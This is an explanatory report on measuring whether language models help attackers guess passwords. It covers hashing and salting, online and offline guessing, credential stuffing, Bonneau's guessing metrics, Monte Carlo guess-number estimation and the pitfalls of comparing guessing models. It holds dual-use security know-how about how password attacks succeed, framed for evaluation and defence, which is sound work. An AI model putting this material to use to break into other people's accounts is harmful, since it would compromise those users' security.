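# Measuring whether language models help attackers guess passwords, and handling the data such tests need

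## Passwords, guessing attacks and the question evaluators ask

Password guessing means trying candidate passwords until one works. It succeeds because people pick predictable passwords, such as names, words, dates and small variations on passwords they already use elsewhere. Security researchers have studied such attacks since the 1970s, partly to learn what attackers can do and partly to steer users away from weak choices. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a newer tool that attackers might use. These models compute which text is likely to follow the text before it, so they seem well suited to guessing passwords, which are short pieces of text that people made up. Testing whether they make an attacker better at guessing is harder than it looks, and it usually requires large collections of passwords that belonged to real people.

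### How services store passwords

A well-run service keeps no readable copy of its users' passwords. When a user picks a password, the service runs it through a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a fixed-length string (the hash) and is practically impossible to reverse. The service stores the hash, and at each login it hashes what the visitor typed and checks whether the result matches. A thief who copies the file of hashes cannot read the passwords from it, but can hash likely passwords and look for matches.

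Services make this harder with a salt, a random value that they generate for each account, mix into the password before hashing and store beside the hash. Two users with the same password then have different hashes. Without salt, an attacker can hash each candidate once and compare the result with every account in the file, or look up the hashes in a precomputed table. Salt makes such tables useless and forces the attacker to repeat the work for each account, so trying G candidates against N accounts takes about G × N hash computations instead of G. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) requires a salt of at least 32 bits, which allows about four billion values, in *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of its login guidelines for federal agencies.

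The guidelines also call for a hashing scheme with an adjustable work factor, a setting that makes every computation slow. *Measuring Real-World Accuracies and Biases in Modeling Password Guessability* (Ur, Segreti and colleagues, 2015) reports that attackers can make 10^14 guesses in hours against a fast hash function such as MD5; functions such as bcrypt and scrypt resist by requiring many repetitions or a lot of memory. If a slow hash takes 10,000 times as long to compute, the same hardware makes only 10^10 guesses in the time it would have needed for 10^14. *Monte Carlo Strength Evaluation* (Dell'Amico and Filippone) describes slow hashing as in effect multiplying the strength of every password by a constant. The service must then do extra computation whenever a legitimate user logs in. NIST also recommends a last step that uses a secret key, which the service keeps apart from the hashes.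 As long as that key stays secret, guessing against the stolen file is impractical.

### Online and offline guessing

In offline guessing, an attacker tests guesses against a stolen file of password hashes on their own machines. Only computing power limits the attack, and NIST's *Strength of Passwords*, an appendix to the same guidelines, puts attackers' capacity at many billions of hashes per second. Online guessing goes through a live login page, where the service can count failures. NIST requires a service to disable a password after at most 100 consecutive failed attempts on an account. Many services could reasonably set a lower limit, such as the ten attempts that Pal, Daniel and colleagues give as an example in *Beyond Credential Stuffing*.

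*Pushing on String*, an analysis of password defences for network administrators, estimates that an online attack will make at most 10^6 guesses per account and a credible offline attack at least 10^14. The online figure is far above the NIST limit, but services do not always enforce a limit. *Fast, Lean, and Accurate* (Melicher, Ur and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the 2014 theft of celebrities' photographs from Apple's iCloud, for which a missing limit is the suspected cause. The offline figure is based on a hypothetical attack in which 1,000 graphics processors, each testing a billion guesses per second, work on a million accounts for four months. That comes to about 10^13 guesses per account, a tenth of the stated threshold. *Pushing on String* acknowledges that both numbers are coarse estimates, but the gap between them is so wide that a factor of ten hardly matters.

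Offline guessing depends on an earlier theft, and it makes sense only where the service hashed and salted its passwords properly, because a thief can simply read passwords stored as plain text. Florencio, Herley and van Oorschot found in *An Administrator's Guide to Internet Password Research* that offline attacks arise in much more limited circumstances than people generally believe, and in only a minority of the breaches then recently reported. Melicher and colleagues describe thefts of hashed password databases as frequent. Both can be true, since a minority of many breaches can still be a large number. Melicher and colleagues also describe offline guessing that involves no breached login database. A password may protect an encrypted disk or the contents of a password manager, and anyone who obtains the encrypted file can make unlimited guesses.

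### Trawling, targeted attacks and credential stuffing

In a trawling attack, the attacker tries to get into as many accounts as possible, without targeting a particular person. For example, an attacker with the usernames of 200,000 customers of an online shop might try the same popular password on each. In the leaked collection that Pal and colleagues analysed, 0.9% of users had the most popular password, and about 11% had one of the thousand most popular. If the shop's customers chose passwords in the same way, one guess per account would open about 1,800 accounts, and a limit on failed attempts per account would not prevent this. This is one reason NIST requires services to refuse passwords from a list of common and already compromised ones.

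A targeted attack aims at one known person. For example, an invented teacher, Marta Lind, has a public profile that shows her birthday and her dog's name, and her password for a hiking forum leaked some years ago. An attacker who wants her email account would start from those details, perhaps trying the forum password with a different year at the end. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Targeted online password guessing*, call a password leaked from another of the same person's accounts a "sister password". They studied online attacks, where the server allows very few attempts, so success depends almost entirely on trying the likeliest passwords first.

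Credential stuffing means trying leaked username and password pairs unchanged on other services. If Marta's forum password also opens her airline account, the attacker gets in on the first try without guessing. *Targeted Password Guessing Using k-Nearest Neighbors* (Li and Wang) cites research in which 20% to 59% of users reuse a password exactly and 21% to 33% make slight changes to an old one.

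Password reuse can inflate the apparent success of a guessing method. In a simulation by Pal and colleagues, an attacker who knew one leaked password for each user compromised more than 48% of accounts in under a thousand guesses. Trying only the unmodified leaked passwords worked about 40% of the time. The neural network that generated variations on them therefore added roughly eight percentage points, and crediting it with the whole 48% would overstate its contribution by a factor of six. In a separate simulation of accounts whose owners could no longer use the leaked password, the attack compromised 16%.

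### Ways of getting a password without guessing

Attackers steal many passwords without guessing them. In phishing, the victim types the password into a fake page that imitates the real service. Malicious software can record keystrokes as the user logs in. An intruder already inside a company's network may find a password in plain text in a configuration file or an email. *Pushing on String* groups the non-guessing methods as capture attacks. A strong password does not protect against them, and NIST notes that keystroke logging and phishing work as well on a long, complex password as on a simple one.

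The boundary affects what a test result means. Suppose evaluators ask a model that can operate a computer to break into a practice network, and it finds the administrator's password in a forgotten script and logs in. That may be serious, but the test has measured the model's ability to search files. Writing convincing phishing messages likewise shows skill at persuasion, so neither result should count toward a measure of password guessing.

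### The methods a language model must beat

Attackers had effective guessing programs long before language models. According to Dell'Amico and Filippone's summary, Robert Morris and Ken Thompson reported in 1979 that computers could guess a substantial fraction of the passwords on Unix systems. Later methods mostly improved the order of the guesses. A probabilistic method assigns every possible password a probability and tries the most likely first. A password's guess number is the count of guesses a method makes before reaching it, and a probabilistic method gives common passwords low guess numbers.

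Some guessing programs start from a word list of dictionary words and previously leaked passwords, then apply transformation rules that alter each entry in ways people commonly do, such as adding a digit or replacing a letter with a similar-looking symbol. Hashcat and John the Ripper are the best-known tools of this type. Professional password-recovery specialists write and reorder the rules by hand as they work.

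*Markov models* use counts from a large set of real passwords to estimate how likely each character is, given the few characters before it. The probability of a whole password is the product of those estimates. Using more of the preceding characters can improve the guesses, but the model may then merely reproduce its training data.

*Probabilistic grammars.* A grammar of this kind breaks passwords into templates, such as six letters followed by two digits, and the pieces that fill them. If 5% of passwords follow that template, 0.1% of six-letter pieces are a certain word and 2% of two-digit pieces are a certain number, the combination has a probability of 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.02, or one in a million. (The percentages are invented.)

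Melicher and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network to predict the next character of a password. This kind of network processes a sequence one element at a time and retains information about earlier elements. Theirs generally guessed more passwords than the older methods, especially beyond 10^10 guesses. They could compress it to a few hundred kilobytes, small enough to run inside a web page and warn users about weak passwords.

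Dell'Amico and Filippone found that the best automatic method depends on how many guesses the attacker can make. Ur and colleagues hired professionals from a password-recovery firm, who adapted their strategy as they worked. The professionals outperformed every fully automatic approach, although often only after billions or trillions of guesses. A language model that beats one standard program run with default settings may therefore still give a competent attacker nothing new.

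### Two roles for a language model

A language model trained on leaked passwords can generate guesses much as a Markov model does, but with far more parameters. PassGPT, an early example, uses the architecture of OpenAI's GPT-2 and was trained only on leaked passwords. *PassGPT+* (2026) instead starts with a model already trained on general language, on the theory that regularities of ordinary language carry over to passwords. *Password Guessing Using Large Language Models*, by Zou, An and Wang, also adapts existing general models, training a small number of additional parameters and leaving the rest unchanged. Their system covers four situations, according to what the attacker knows: nothing about the person, personal details, one or more of the person's other passwords, or both details and passwords.

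The model can also work as an assistant that answers questions and writes code, or as an agent that operates software on its own over many steps. In this role it might help a beginner understand what kind of file he has, or save an expert some hours of routine work, while a conventional program does all the guessing. Some experiments fall between the roles because the researchers ask a general model for likely passwords without training it on any. *When Intelligence Fails* (2025) took this approach and reported poor results. Its experiments tested how well the models guess when prompted, but not how much they could help someone who asks them for advice and runs an ordinary guessing program.

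### The evaluator's question and the data it needs

An evaluator wants to know what an attacker can do with the model that they couldn't already do with the free tools and leaked word lists in circulation. If a new model guesses 30% of a test set and a well-configured older program guesses 28% with the same number of tries, the improvement is two percentage points, and the 30% alone is a poor measure of the added danger. When the model serves as an assistant, the evaluator has to compare people who have it with people who have all the same resources except the model. The difference in what they achieve is the model's uplift.

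Either comparison needs realistic passwords, which are hard to obtain honestly. Program-generated passwords reflect the program's assumptions about people, so a guesser that shares those assumptions will look better than it is. Another option is to ask people to create passwords for research. Ur and colleagues tested their methods on 13,345 passwords that paid participants had created, partly because the recovery firm's analysts would already have known the passwords in any major leak. For the simplest of their four sets, they repeated the analysis on passwords from two real leaks, one of them from the gaming site RockYou, and got approximately the same results. The study still trained its guessing programs on leaked passwords. Real attackers do the same, so leaving those passwords out would have understated attackers' abilities.

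Research on targeted attacks requires even more sensitive data. Ur and colleagues studied trawling attacks, so they could remove usernames and other identifying information from the leaks they used. Researchers studying how one person varies a password across several sites need to know which passwords belong to the same person. Pal and colleagues used a leaked compilation of 1.4 billion email-password pairs. Two of the researchers found their own passwords in it, and the team declined to print its web address. Li and Wang's experiments cover 12 datasets with 4.8 billion passwords.

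The work also creates new sensitive material. A trained guesser that performs well can be used in attacks, and it may have memorised some of the passwords in its training data. *When Intelligence Fails* lists memorisation, privacy and misuse among the concerns that limit the supply of large password collections for training. A test against real hashes leaves the evaluator with a list of recovered passwords, some of which may still open their owners' accounts.

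## Guess numbers and guessing curves

To compare guessing methods, an evaluator needs a measure of how hard passwords are to guess. Length requirements and entropy scores don't take any attack into account, and they often mislead. Researchers now mostly count guesses instead. They calculate what share of accounts in a population a given number of guesses would open. They also calculate a single password's guess number, which is how many guesses a particular method needs to reach it.

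### Length, entropy and average guesswork

Websites have long judged passwords by their length and the types of characters in them. Length matters because a program can try every possible short password, and NIST still treats it as a primary factor in strength. But neither feature measures how many other people chose the same password. Attackers also know how users tend to meet character requirements. In NIST's example, a user who would have chosen "password" is likely to choose "Password1!" if a site requires a capital letter, a digit and a symbol.

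In 2006 NIST published a rule of thumb that converted a password's length and character types into bits of "entropy", where each extra bit should double the attacker's work. In *Guess again (and again and again)*, Kelley, Komanduri and colleagues compared this rule with simulated attacks on 12,000 passwords that paid participants had created under seven password policies. The rule gave 30 bits both to a policy requiring at least 16 characters and to one requiring at least eight characters with mixed types and no dictionary word. In the simulated attacks, passwords created under the 16-character policy resisted guessing very well compared with those created under the other policies. Overall, the researchers found only a very limited relationship between entropy and actual guessability.

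Weir, Aggarwal and colleagues tested the same rule in *Testing Metrics for Password Creation Policies* by attacking leaked passwords from several websites, including one set of more than 32 million. Bonneau cites both projects in *The science of guessing* as evidence that such estimates predict cracking difficulty poorly. NIST has since changed its approach. The current edition of its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Lefkovitz and colleagues, 2025) describes the entropy of user-chosen passwords as challenging to estimate and bases its advice mainly on length.

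The rule of thumb borrowed its name from Shannon entropy, which has an exact definition. If the possible passwords have probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, the entropy of the distribution is

H = p₁ × log₂(1/p₁) + p₂ × log₂(1/p₂) + p₃ × log₂(1/p₃) + …

Entropy describes a whole distribution, so a single password has no entropy in this sense. Even for a distribution, entropy measures the wrong task. It is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify a password when each question can cover any set of candidates, such as "is it one of these thousand?" An attacker with a login page or a stolen hash can test only one candidate at a time.

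Passwords can have high entropy as a group even when many of them are easy to guess. Suppose half the users have the same password and the other half have random 128-bit strings. The entropy is 65 bits, which sounds very secure, but an attacker can open half the accounts with one guess per account.

Average guesswork comes closer to describing an attack. It is the expected number of guesses for an attacker who tries passwords in the best order and never gives up:

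G = 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + 3 × p₃ + …

A few very strong passwords can dominate the average. In the RockYou leak, Bonneau found more than twenty users (over one in 2^21) whose passwords looked like random 128-bit strings. Guessing such a string takes about 2^127 attempts on average, so these users alone raise the average for the whole site to at least 2^106. Nobody could make that many guesses, and the average doesn't show how hard the passwords of the millions of other accounts are to guess.

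### Measuring partial success

Real attackers stop early. Online, they run out of permitted attempts; offline, they give up once further guesses open too few accounts. Bonneau therefore recommends measures of partial guessing. They assume an ideal attacker who knows exactly how common every password is and tries the most common first, but knows nothing about individual users. Suppose a population uses only five passwords:

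| Password | Probability | Share of accounts open after this guess |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 50% |
| B | 0.20 | 70% |
| C | 0.15 | 85% |
| D | 0.10 | 95% |
| E | 0.05 | 100% |

Plotting the last column against the number of guesses gives the guessing curve for this population.

*Success within a fixed number of guesses.* If the attacker can make β guesses per account, the expected share of accounts opened is

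λ(β) = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_β

Two guesses open 0.5 + 0.2, or 70% of accounts. This measure suits online attacks, where the service sets the limit.

*Guesses needed for a target success rate.* If the attacker wants to open a share α of the accounts, the number of guesses to allow for each account is

μ(α) = the smallest number m for which λ(m) ≥ α

One guess falls short of a 60% target but two reach it, so μ(0.6) = 2. Published cracking results often take this form, giving the size of a word list and the share of accounts it opened.

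*Alpha-guesswork.* An attacker who allows two guesses per account doesn't always use both, because a correct first guess ends the work on that account. Alpha-guesswork is the average number of guesses actually made per account. With m = μ(α), the formula is

G(α) = m × (1 − λ(m)) + 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + … + m × pₘ

The first term covers accounts on which all m guesses fail, and the rest cover accounts that open at the first guess, the second guess and so on. For the 60% target, the attacker fails twice on 30% of accounts, succeeds on the first guess on 50% and succeeds on the second on 20%. The average is 2 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.5 guesses. With a target of 100%, alpha-guesswork equals ordinary average guesswork, which is 2 for these five passwords.

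Bonneau converts all three measures into bits by finding the set of equally likely passwords that would resist the same attack equally well. For success within β guesses, the size of that set is β / λ(β). Two guesses with 70% success correspond to 2 / 0.7, or about 2.9 equally likely passwords, which is 1.5 bits. For alpha-guesswork, the conversion is

bits = log₂(2 × G(α) / λ(m) − 1) − log₂(2 − λ(m))

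At the 60% target, this gives about 1.3 bits. Five equally likely passwords would give 2.3 bits on each of these measures at any target. The 1.3-bit figure is lower because people choose some passwords more often than others.

No single target describes a distribution completely. In the population where half the users share a password, opening 50% of accounts is easy but opening 51% is hopeless. Bonneau cites proofs that such gaps can be arbitrarily large, and recommends looking at the whole curve. If a summary figure is needed, he suggests the success rate within ten guesses for online attacks and the effort needed to open half the accounts for offline attacks.

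### What Bonneau found at Yahoo

Bonneau applied these measures to the passwords of 69,301,337 Yahoo users who logged in during 48 hours in May 2011. He worked only with counts of how often each password occurred and never saw the passwords. The table compares his results, in bits, with those for two leaked collections. The last two columns use alpha-guesswork.

| Source of passwords | Users | 1 guess | 10 guesses | 25% of accounts | 50% of accounts |
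|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo | 69.3 million | 6.5 | 9.1 | 17.6 | 21.6 |
| RockYou | 32.6 million | 6.8 | 8.9 | 15.9 | 19.8 |
| Battlefield Heroes (a gaming site) | 0.55 million | 7.7 | 9.8 | 16.5 | 20.0 |

The most common Yahoo password belonged to 1.08% of users. The ten-guess figure of 9.1 bits means ten well-chosen guesses per account would open about 1.8% of accounts. As a rule of thumb, Bonneau rounds his results to 10 bits against online attacks and 20 bits against offline ones.

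For an attacker who wants half the accounts, 21.6 bits corresponds to about 3.2 million equally likely passwords, or one opened account for every 1.6 million guesses. At that rate, hardware that could make only 10^10 guesses against a slow hash would still open about 6,000 accounts. Bonneau concludes that no practical amount of repeated hashing can stop an offline attacker from breaking into many accounts. Yahoo placed few restrictions on passwords, however, and he notes that a stricter policy might have produced considerably stronger ones.

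The estimates are more reliable for common passwords than for rare ones. For a password that occurs f times in the sample, the relative error in its estimated probability is about 1/√f, so 100 occurrences give an error of about 10%. But 42.5% of the users had a password that nobody else in the sample had, and one occurrence is too few to estimate a password's true probability well. To estimate the effort of opening half the accounts, Bonneau had to assume a mathematical form for the distribution of rare passwords. A statistical test rejected that form as an exact description, but the estimates it produced were within one bit of each other for samples from 500,000 users to the full 69 million. Dell'Amico and Filippone conclude that the ideal attacker's success against rarer passwords, which most users choose, remains uncertain.

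Bonneau also compared hundreds of subgroups and found none whose password distribution was strong. Ten guesses per account would open between 0.5% and 5.5% of accounts, depending on the group. Users who had stored a payment card avoided the most common passwords somewhat more often, which gave their group 10.5 bits of strength against ten guesses, but they did no better than average against offline attacks. A registration form with a six-character minimum and a graphical strength indicator made almost no difference against online attacks and added about one bit against offline ones. In *The science of password guessing*, a summary of the work on Light Blue Touchpaper, Bonneau suggests that people may naturally produce uneven distributions, or that the number of sites asking for passwords may have tired them. He finds the first explanation more plausible because the pattern is so consistent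 across cultures and languages.

Popular passwords also overlap between groups. Bonneau simulated attacks of 1,000 guesses per account, using lists of passwords popular with speakers of various languages. The worst mismatch, a Vietnamese list used against French speakers, cut the success rate by a factor of 4.8. A single list of the most popular passwords across all of Yahoo did much better, opening 7.9% of English speakers' accounts, compared with 8.0% for a list made for them. Its worst loss was a factor of 2.2, for Portuguese speakers. An attacker with a good general list therefore gets most of the success available in the first thousand guesses, at least against English speakers, which leaves a language model little room to improve on the list in a trawling attack of this size.

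### The ideal attacker and an actual guessing program

Bonneau's measures describe how hard a distribution is to guess. Any real guessing program must estimate which passwords are common, usually from leaks at other sites, and it gets some wrong. Suppose a program trained elsewhere gives B a probability of 0.5 and A a probability of 0.2, but matches the table for the rest. It tries B first, so its first guess opens 20% of accounts, while the ideal attacker's would open 50%. After two guesses, both have opened 70%. A's guess number under this program is 2, although A is the most common password.

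A guess number therefore depends on both the password and the guessing method, and changing the method can change it enormously. Bonneau recounts that Dell'Amico and colleagues attacked a set of MySpace passwords three years after the security expert Bruce Schneier had analysed it, and were about a hundred times more efficient simply because they chose a better word list. Anyone who had treated the earlier result as a property of the passwords alone would have greatly overestimated their strength.

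No trawling program can do better than the ideal attacker on average, so the ideal curve would show how much room for improvement a new model has. But researchers can measure this curve only for fairly small guessing budgets. In *Towards a Rigorous Statistical Analysis of Empirical Password Datasets* (2021), Blocki and Liu derive upper and lower limits on the curve from a sample of passwords and compare them with the curves of actual cracking models. In the later *Confident Monte Carlo*, Liu, Blocki and Bai point out that the gap between these limits widens rapidly even for moderate budgets such as 10^7 guesses. An offline attack can involve millions of times as many guesses.

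### Estimating a guess number without making the guesses

The direct way to find a guess number is to run the program until it produces the password. Kelley and colleagues, who introduced the term, built calculators that could find it more efficiently for particular algorithms. Dell'Amico and Filippone report that the calculation for a probabilistic grammar still took a cluster of 64 computers several days to cover about 2^45 guesses (3.5 × 10^13). They found a way to estimate a guess number in a fraction of a second, even for passwords that would take around 2^80 guesses.

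Under a probabilistic model, a password's guess number depends on how many others the model considers likelier. If three are likelier, the password is the fourth guess. The method, called a Monte Carlo estimator because it relies on random draws, estimates the number of likelier passwords in four steps:

1. Draw n passwords at random from the model, so that each comes up with exactly the probability the model gives it. Repeats are allowed.
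2. Give each drawn password a weight equal to one divided by its probability.
3. Add up the weights of the drawn passwords that are likelier than the target.
4. Divide the sum by n.

As a formula:

estimate = (1/n) × the sum of 1/p(b) over every drawn password b with p(b) > p(target)

The weights correct for unequal chances of selection. A password with a probability of one in a thousand appears on average once in a thousand draws, so each appearance counts a thousand times.

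Suppose a model's probabilities match the five-password table, and the target is D. Three passwords are more likely than D (A, B and C), and their weights are 2, 5 and about 6.67. If four draws produce A, A, B and C, the estimate of that number is (2 + 2 + 5 + 6.67) / 4, or about 3.9. If they produce A, A, A and B, it is (2 + 2 + 2 + 5) / 4 = 2.75. The first estimate is too high mainly because C, which has a large weight, made up a quarter of the draws despite having a probability of only 0.15. The second is too low because C was never drawn.

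The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its errors cancel on average. In a single draw, each likelier password appears with probability p and then contributes 1/p, so its expected contribution is p × 1/p = 1. Other passwords contribute nothing, so the expected total is the number of likelier passwords, which is the quantity being estimated. In the example, it is 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.15 × 6.67 = 3. An estimate from n draws is the average of n single-draw estimates, so it has the same expected value.

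The typical size of the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many draws. The variance of the estimate is

(the sum of 1/p over all likelier passwords − the square of their number) / n

For target D, the numerator is 2 + 5 + 6.67 − 9, or about 4.67, so the standard deviation is about 1.1 with four draws and 0.02 with 10,000. For real password models, Dell'Amico and Filippone found that 100 to 1,000 draws give the right order of magnitude and that 100,000 give a relative error of around 1%. A program needs to make the draws only once. It can sort them by probability and store running totals of the weights, then estimate another password's guess number with a quick lookup. *Revisiting Monte Carlo Strength Evaluation* (Stanek, 2024) puts the memory needed for a 10,000-draw sample at 160 kilobytes.

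Stanek also examined what happens when passwords have equal probabilities. The method counts only strictly more likely passwords, so every password in a tied group gets the group's lowest rank, a cautious choice that treats each as easier to guess. Ties also waste draws. In samples of 10,000 from a probabilistic grammar, around 44% of the draws repeated a probability already in the sample. In a test on about 92,000 of the most likely passwords, drawing until the sample held 10,000 different probabilities reduced the probability-weighted average error from 16.5 ranks to 11.8. Precision remained poor for unlikely passwords.

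An evaluator with several models needs to convert their probabilities to guess numbers, because the probabilities are not directly comparable. In Dell'Amico and Filippone's example, a password with probability 2^-15 could be the first guess of one model and the thousandth of another.

### When an unbiased estimate is badly wrong

An unbiased estimator of guess numbers can still be wrong almost every time it is used. Liu and colleagues show this with a model in which each password is half as likely as the one before: 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. In a sample of about a thousand draws, the chance of seeing any password beyond the twentieth is only about one in a thousand. Without such a draw, every password beyond the twentieth gets the same estimate, whether it is the fiftieth guess or the billionth. The estimator is unbiased because a sample very occasionally includes an extremely rare password,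 whose enormous weight offsets the underestimates from other samples. An evaluator who draws one sample will almost certainly underestimate the guess numbers of these rare passwords.

More careful arithmetic cannot solve this. Liu and colleagues construct two models that differ only in passwords so rare that a million random draws will almost certainly miss them all. The same password is guess number 81 in one model and roughly guess number one trillion in the other. Any method that relies only on random draws and computed probabilities must give the same answer for both models, so it is wrong for at least one. The researchers chose these models to expose the weakness and do not present them as typical.

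They did find a related failure with real passwords. They trained a probabilistic grammar on a leaked set called Bfield and tested it on 25,000 passwords withheld from training. The grammar gave 43% of the test passwords a probability of zero, so it would never guess them, and its true curve cannot rise above 57%. Yet the estimated curve jumped to 100% at around 10^20 guesses. The estimator treats a password with zero probability as less likely than everything in the sample, and gives it a guess number equal to the total of all the weights divided by n. This number is finite, so once the guess budget exceeds it, the calculation counts all of these passwords as guessed.

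Confident Monte Carlo gives upper and lower bounds on a password's guess number that hold with a stated confidence. One pair of bounds is the ordinary estimate plus or minus a margin. For a password with probability q, the margin is ε/q, where ε is a small number that the evaluator chooses. The chance that either bound fails is at most e^(−2nε²), where n is the number of draws. The margin grows as q shrinks, so the bounds are further apart for rarer passwords. For a password to which the Bfield grammar gave a probability of 10^-19, the bounds were 2.3 × 10^15 and 1.3 × 10^17 guesses, more than a factor of 50 apart.

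For rare passwords, subtracting the margin can produce a useless negative number, so the researchers add another lower bound. The estimate is never negative and is right on average, so it is more than three times the true value at most a third of the time. If an evaluator makes many separate estimates, it is very unlikely that more than half of them will be that high, so a third of the median estimate is a safe lower bound. In their experiments, Liu and colleagues took the median of 186 estimates, each based on 5,120 draws.

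The same approach gives bounds on a whole guessing curve. For any probability, an evaluator can count exactly how many test passwords the model assigns at least that probability. Only the number of guesses needed to reach that point is uncertain, so the bounds apply to that number. The curve is also capped at the share of test passwords with a probability above zero, which prevents the false jump to 100%. If the test passwords are a random sample from a larger population, the evaluator also needs to allow for sampling error, which is about one percentage point for 25,000 passwords.

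On the Bfield passwords, the grammar's upper and lower curves were less than five percentage points apart for most budgets between about 10^5 and 10^20 guesses, and the ordinary estimate lay between them. Liu and colleagues conclude that the ordinary method is reasonable when the budget is not too large, but that each new model or dataset needs its own check. Some published comparisons use budgets well above 10^20. *KAPG* (2025), which combines a password model with external knowledge, uses the ordinary method to compare cracking rates at 10^25 guesses. Hardly any attacker could make that many guesses, and a difference between methods at that budget is not reliable without bounds.

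### Which models allow the estimate

The estimator works only if the evaluator can calculate the model's probability for any given password and draw random passwords with exactly those probabilities. This is possible with Markov models, probabilistic grammars and neural networks such as the one by Melicher and colleagues. The estimator does not work with Hashcat and John the Ripper in their rule-based modes, because they assign no probabilities to their guesses. Other researchers have developed separate techniques for calculating guess numbers for those tools.

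A language model trained on passwords can also qualify if the evaluator has the model itself. The evaluator multiplies the probabilities the model gives to successive pieces of text to get the probability of a complete password. Some models use pieces several characters long and can build the same password in more than one way, so the evaluator must add up the probabilities of all the ways. Common settings that make a model's output less random also change the chance of drawing each password, so the probabilities used as weights must be computed with the same settings.

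Researchers do not always use the estimator, even when they have the model. *PassGPT+* draws unique passwords from each model up to a fixed number and counts how many appear in the test set. This count does not give guess numbers, because random draws do not come in order of probability, so a likely password can turn up late or not at all.

A chat model that returns only text does not meet the first requirement. An evaluator can ask it for passwords many times and treat the answers as draws, but has no probabilities to use as weights. Counting repetitions cannot reliably estimate the probabilities of rare passwords. If a password never appears in 1,000 independent answers, its probability is probably below 0.3%, but it could be one in a thousand or one in a trillion, and the guess number depends on which. When the model writes a long list in one answer, each entry depends on the entries before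 it, so the entries are not independent draws from one distribution.

For such a model, the evaluator has to collect actual guesses in a fixed order, remove duplicates and record the position at which each test password appears. The resulting guessing curve ends at the last guess collected. If the model supplied 10,000 unique guesses, the test does not measure its performance at 10^10, and extending the curve that far would require an assumption about passwords the model never produced.

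## What makes a comparison between guessing methods fair

A method's score depends on the test as well as the method. Researchers decide which passwords to use, how to divide them between training and testing, how long a password may be, how many guesses to allow and which older methods to run alongside the new one. Published studies differ on all these choices, and some of the differences change a score by more than the gap between two methods' scores.

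*MAYA* (Corrias, De Gaspari and colleagues, 2025) compares six password-guessing models under one protocol, using eight collections of leaked passwords and more than 15,000 hours of computing. All six models learn from real passwords and generate new ones. The oldest, FLA, is a 2016 neural network by Melicher and colleagues, named after their paper *Fast, Lean, and Accurate*. PassGPT and VGPT2 build on GPT-2's architecture. PassGAN and PLR-GAN are generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates passwords and another learns to tell them from real ones. PassFlow uses a reversible mapping between passwords and points in a numerical space. The table gives the share of distinct test passwords that each model matched with 500 million guesses.

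| Model | RockYou | Average when training and test passwords come from the same leak | Average when they come from different languages and cultures |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLA | 60.47% | 49.21% | 23.27% |
| PassGPT | 48.85% | 37.21% | 14.24% |
| PLR-GAN | 19.65% | 14.88% | 9.70% |
| PassFlow | 18.46% | 12.76% | 16.17% |
| VGPT2 | 17.90% | 11.79% | 7.01% |
| PassGAN | 12.36% | 8.85% | 6.52% |

FLA, the 2016 network, beat PassGPT, which is seven years newer, by almost 12 percentage points on RockYou, but the two models' guesses were chosen differently. For FLA, Corrias and colleagues listed the passwords above a probability threshold, sorted them and kept the most probable 500 million. PassGPT generated passwords by random draws, and on average only 73% of its output was distinct. If that average holds for RockYou, PassGPT made about 366 million different guesses, in no particular order. Some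 of FLA's lead may therefore come from the sorting.

### The test passwords

RockYou made games for social networks. Its 2009 leak contains 14.3 million distinct passwords and has become the standard test collection. Kelley and colleagues caution that the file includes entries that are not passwords and are hard to filter out, that nobody knows whether it is complete, and that users may not have cared much about a gaming account.

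RockYou passwords are also easy to guess. About 42% contain only lowercase letters. In the leak from 000webhost, a free web-hosting service, 93% combine letters and digits, probably because the service required it. FLA matched 32% of the 000webhost test passwords, barely half its RockYou score.

Some leaks have been filtered before researchers get them. The thieves who broke into LinkedIn took hashes, so the readable collection contains only passwords that somebody has already cracked. Hitaj and Ateniese (2017) point out in *PassGAN* that this may favour rule-based tools, because they did much of the cracking.

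Researchers can introduce a similar bias when they study a strict password policy by searching a large leak for passwords that happen to comply with it. Kelley and colleagues tested this shortcut on passwords they had collected from paid participants. Their attacks guessed 40.9% of the passwords created under a strict policy, but only 25.8% of the compliant passwords created by people who didn't have to follow that policy. Kelley and colleagues suspect that the second group came from the users who make the most complex passwords.

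### Splitting the data and removing overlap

Researchers commonly train on 80% of a leak and test on the remaining 20%, so popular passwords appear in both sets. In Hitaj and Ateniese's RockYou data, limited to passwords of at most ten characters, the test set had 3,094,199 distinct passwords, and 36% of them were also in the training set. An attacker could match that 36% without a model by trying every password in the training set. PassGAN matched 43.6% of the full test set, but only 34.2% of the passwords left after the researchers removed the overlap.

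Removing the overlap from the test set also removes the accounts that are easiest to open. The test part covered 5,919,936 accounts, and 1,978,367 distinct passwords remained after the removal. Nearly all of these must belong to just one account each, because a password shared by several people would probably appear in the larger training part too. The remaining passwords therefore cover only about a third of the accounts. Guessing just the roughly ten million passwords in the training list would open the other two-thirds. PassGAN's 34.2% applies to the remaining third, so its seven billion distinct guesses would add about 11 percentage points to the share of accounts opened.

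Corrias and colleagues delete duplicates from the test set, keep that set fixed and remove the overlap from the training data instead. Under the usual rule, changing the training data also changes the test set, which makes it hard to study how much training data a model needs. Their MAYA rule avoids this, but it removes common test passwords such as 123456 from the training data. A model can still find such passwords by generalising from similar ones, and FLA matched 83% of the most common 5% of test passwords. A real attacker would start with these passwords and would not need a model to generate them. The usual rule is closer to the evaluator's question, because it measures what a model adds to a list the attacker already has.

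The order in which researchers remove duplicates and split the data also matters. The file that *PassGPT+* divides 80/20 has about 11.9 million entries, the same as the number of distinct passwords in Hitaj and Ateniese's data, so duplicates had apparently been removed before the split. This gives even the most popular password a 20% chance of landing only in the test set. When researchers instead split a list of accounts, a popular password almost always lands in both parts and is then removed from the test set. Removing duplicates first therefore gives an easier test set, although a paper would describe either procedure as an 80/20 split with no overlap.

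### Match rate and account success rate

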